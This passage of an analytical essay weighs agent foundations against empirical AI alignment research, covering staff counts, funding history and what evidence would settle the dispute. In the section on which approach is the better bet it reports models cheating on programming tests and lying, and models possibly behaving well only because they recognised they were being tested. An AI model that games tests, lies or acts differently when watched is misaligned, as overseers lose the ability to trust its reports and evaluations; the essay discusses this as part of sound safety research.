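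The standard may also rise. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), offered as one person's intuitions, says that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Suppose a model acts dangerously in one of every 1,000 tasks and does 1,000 tasks a day, so it acts dangerously about once a day. Its successor does so in only one of every 10,000 tasks, but people trust it with far more work. It does 100,000 tasks a day and so acts dangerously about ten times a day. On Laudan's account, researchers have made progress, even though people are in more danger.

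### Results per researcher

Far more people work on experiments than on agent foundations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of 604 full-time workers at active organisations in technical AI safety. Only eight are at organisations it classes under agent foundations: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. It lists another ten for MIRI but marks that entry as closed in 2024.

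These numbers are rough. The analysis is based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and its author calls the final estimates intuitive guesses. One commenter noticed that the figures for past years had been revised upwards and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. The analysis assigns only 85 people to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, but Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work just on adjusting models' behaviour during and after training, mostly at the large AI companies.

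The agent foundations figure could be too high or too low. Scott Garrabrant and other members of MIRI's agent foundations team left in 2024 to continue as independent researchers, and a count of organisations can easily miss them. On the other hand, a correction to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) put Altair's group at about two full-time researchers that year, compared with the five listed for Dovetail in 2025. With numbers this small, adding or removing three people changes any rate a lot.

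A comparison of results per person is badly flawed. It may make agent foundations look far more productive, because the field has two partial results in the status table to empirical research's three, with perhaps a fiftieth of the staff. But the empirical entries describe the work of a few teams, while the headcounts cover everyone in the field, including hundreds of people whose results are not in the table. The agent foundations results date from 2014 to 2016, so we should divide them by the number of people working on them then, not in 2025. Researchers also now use AI agents for much of the experimental work, as Chen and colleagues did, so headcount is no longer a good measure of effort.

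Funding is no easier to compare. In 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, but gave a single grant of $500,000 because it had doubts about the research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years and mentioned those earlier doubts. According to MIRI (2024), the institute began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. By contrast, Arb Research says that most of the industry funds work on adjusting models' behaviour.

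Supporters of agent foundations can attribute its limited results to a lack of money, while critics can say those results explain the lack of money. Both explanations fit Open Philanthropy's decision to hold back money from MIRI because reviewers were unimpressed, which left MIRI with fewer people to produce better work.

More people may also not have helped much. *A note about differential technological development* distinguishes alignment work that many people can do at the same time from work in which each step depends on the one before, and argues that the second kind is holding the field back. Ten people can test ten training methods at once, but they may not find a missing concept ten times as fast as one person. If agent foundations is mostly the second kind, its results per researcher would fall as it grew, so a good rate for a small group would not be a reason to make the group much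 larger.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that experimenters have achieved more per researcher. The opposite is plausible, at least for MIRI's small team around 2016, but nobody has the figures to establish it.

### Which is the better bet now

The case for agent foundations is that its unsolved problems will matter most when AI systems become much more capable. Soares considers success with current models poor evidence about later ones because he expects alignment to fail when a system's abilities suddenly grow. Good behavior in current models can't refute this on its own, since he expects methods to work for a while.

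Some leading experimenters accept part of this argument. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Leike thinks many current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model produces. Once they can't, he says, improving a model would be like trying to raise its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He also reports little progress on hard tasks that have no clear right answer, although his team spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise them.

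But even if experiments won't solve the hardest problems, agent foundations may not solve them either. MIRI, which prioritized agent foundations from 2013, now prioritizes communications and policy. According to its 2024 update, Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, don't think people should attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence and would rather find ways to make humans smarter first. If they are right, neither tradition is promising.

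One reader of the update was more hopeful because, by their estimate, only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to the core problem, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that assumption. A field can therefore look stuck shortly before a breakthrough. But many fields that look stuck really are, so the example gives us little idea of how likely a breakthrough is here.

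One argument for empirical research is that the 2014 agenda was designed for systems unlike those people later built. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed in 2016 that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Today's leading models are neural networks that learn mostly from human writing. A critic discussing MIRI's fundraising appeal quoted the reviewer Clara Collier, who thinks this might count against MIRI's argument because the training text contains human values and ways of thinking.

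Sabien replied that MIRI's argument never depended on how AI would be built. In his view, any system powerful enough to do what people want from it will be very hard to make safe, and deep learning makes this worse because nobody designs the system's inner workings. This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's warnings but a weaker defence of agent foundations as a research programme, because even if every kind of AI shares a danger, the remedy can depend on the details of a particular kind. To be useful, a theorem about ideal agents has to apply, at least approximately, to a neural network. Altair's view that agents can be studied whatever they are made of might eventually answer this objection, but not until researchers have found the right mathematics.

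Experimenters also have some evidence that problems which looked threatening turned out to be manageable. Leike was nervous in early 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and lying. Later models did much better in audits, even though companies kept scaling up this kind of training. The models may have behaved well because they recognised the tests. Leike's team found a set of training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious of being tested, and removed it. The final model was less suspicious and better behaved, so he thinks test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement. He adds that he can't speak for other companies' models.

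He wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and then let it work out what to do next, so that people don't have to align more capable systems directly. He thinks this is feasible because people could still check the work of a model at about their own level. A commenter on his post objected that many copies of one model, or of similar models, would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human scientists catch one another's errors partly because they think differently. The plan also depends on people knowing when to trust a system that will soon be more capable than they are, which is close to a problem that agent foundations researchers posed in 2014.

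Empirical research is clearly the better choice for someone who mainly wants to improve the models companies will release in the next year or two. The evidence doesn't settle whether it is also better than agent foundations for systems far beyond human ability. There is some reason to keep a small group working on agent foundations, since few people do now and an unexpected success could be very valuable. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for supporting MIRI despite its doubts.

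### What would settle the disagreement

Defenders of empirical research would have to show that their methods keep working as models become more capable, including on tasks where people can't easily check the answers. More improvements on existing tests would not be enough. Researchers could commit to a training method in advance, predict how well it would work on the next generation of models, and test it in situations unlike those used to develop it. A series of correct predictions would make the sudden failure Soares describes seem less likely, without ruling it out.

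Defenders of agent foundations would have to show that their theory makes a difference to a real system. They might use it to predict a specific failure before experimenters find it, or to design a safeguard that works better than one found by trial and error. Sabien says MIRI's warnings about deception, cheating and unintended drives are already coming true. To count this as a success for agent foundations, he would need to point to dated, specific predictions and show that they came from the theory rather than from a general suspicion that powerful AI would misbehave.

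Comparing the two traditions' productivity would require a fuller list of results from both, and the staff and money each used over the same years. A funder would also need an estimate of what the next few researchers would achieve in each. The most useful evidence might come from paying a few agent foundations researchers to test their ideas on trained models, because both sides could learn from the result.
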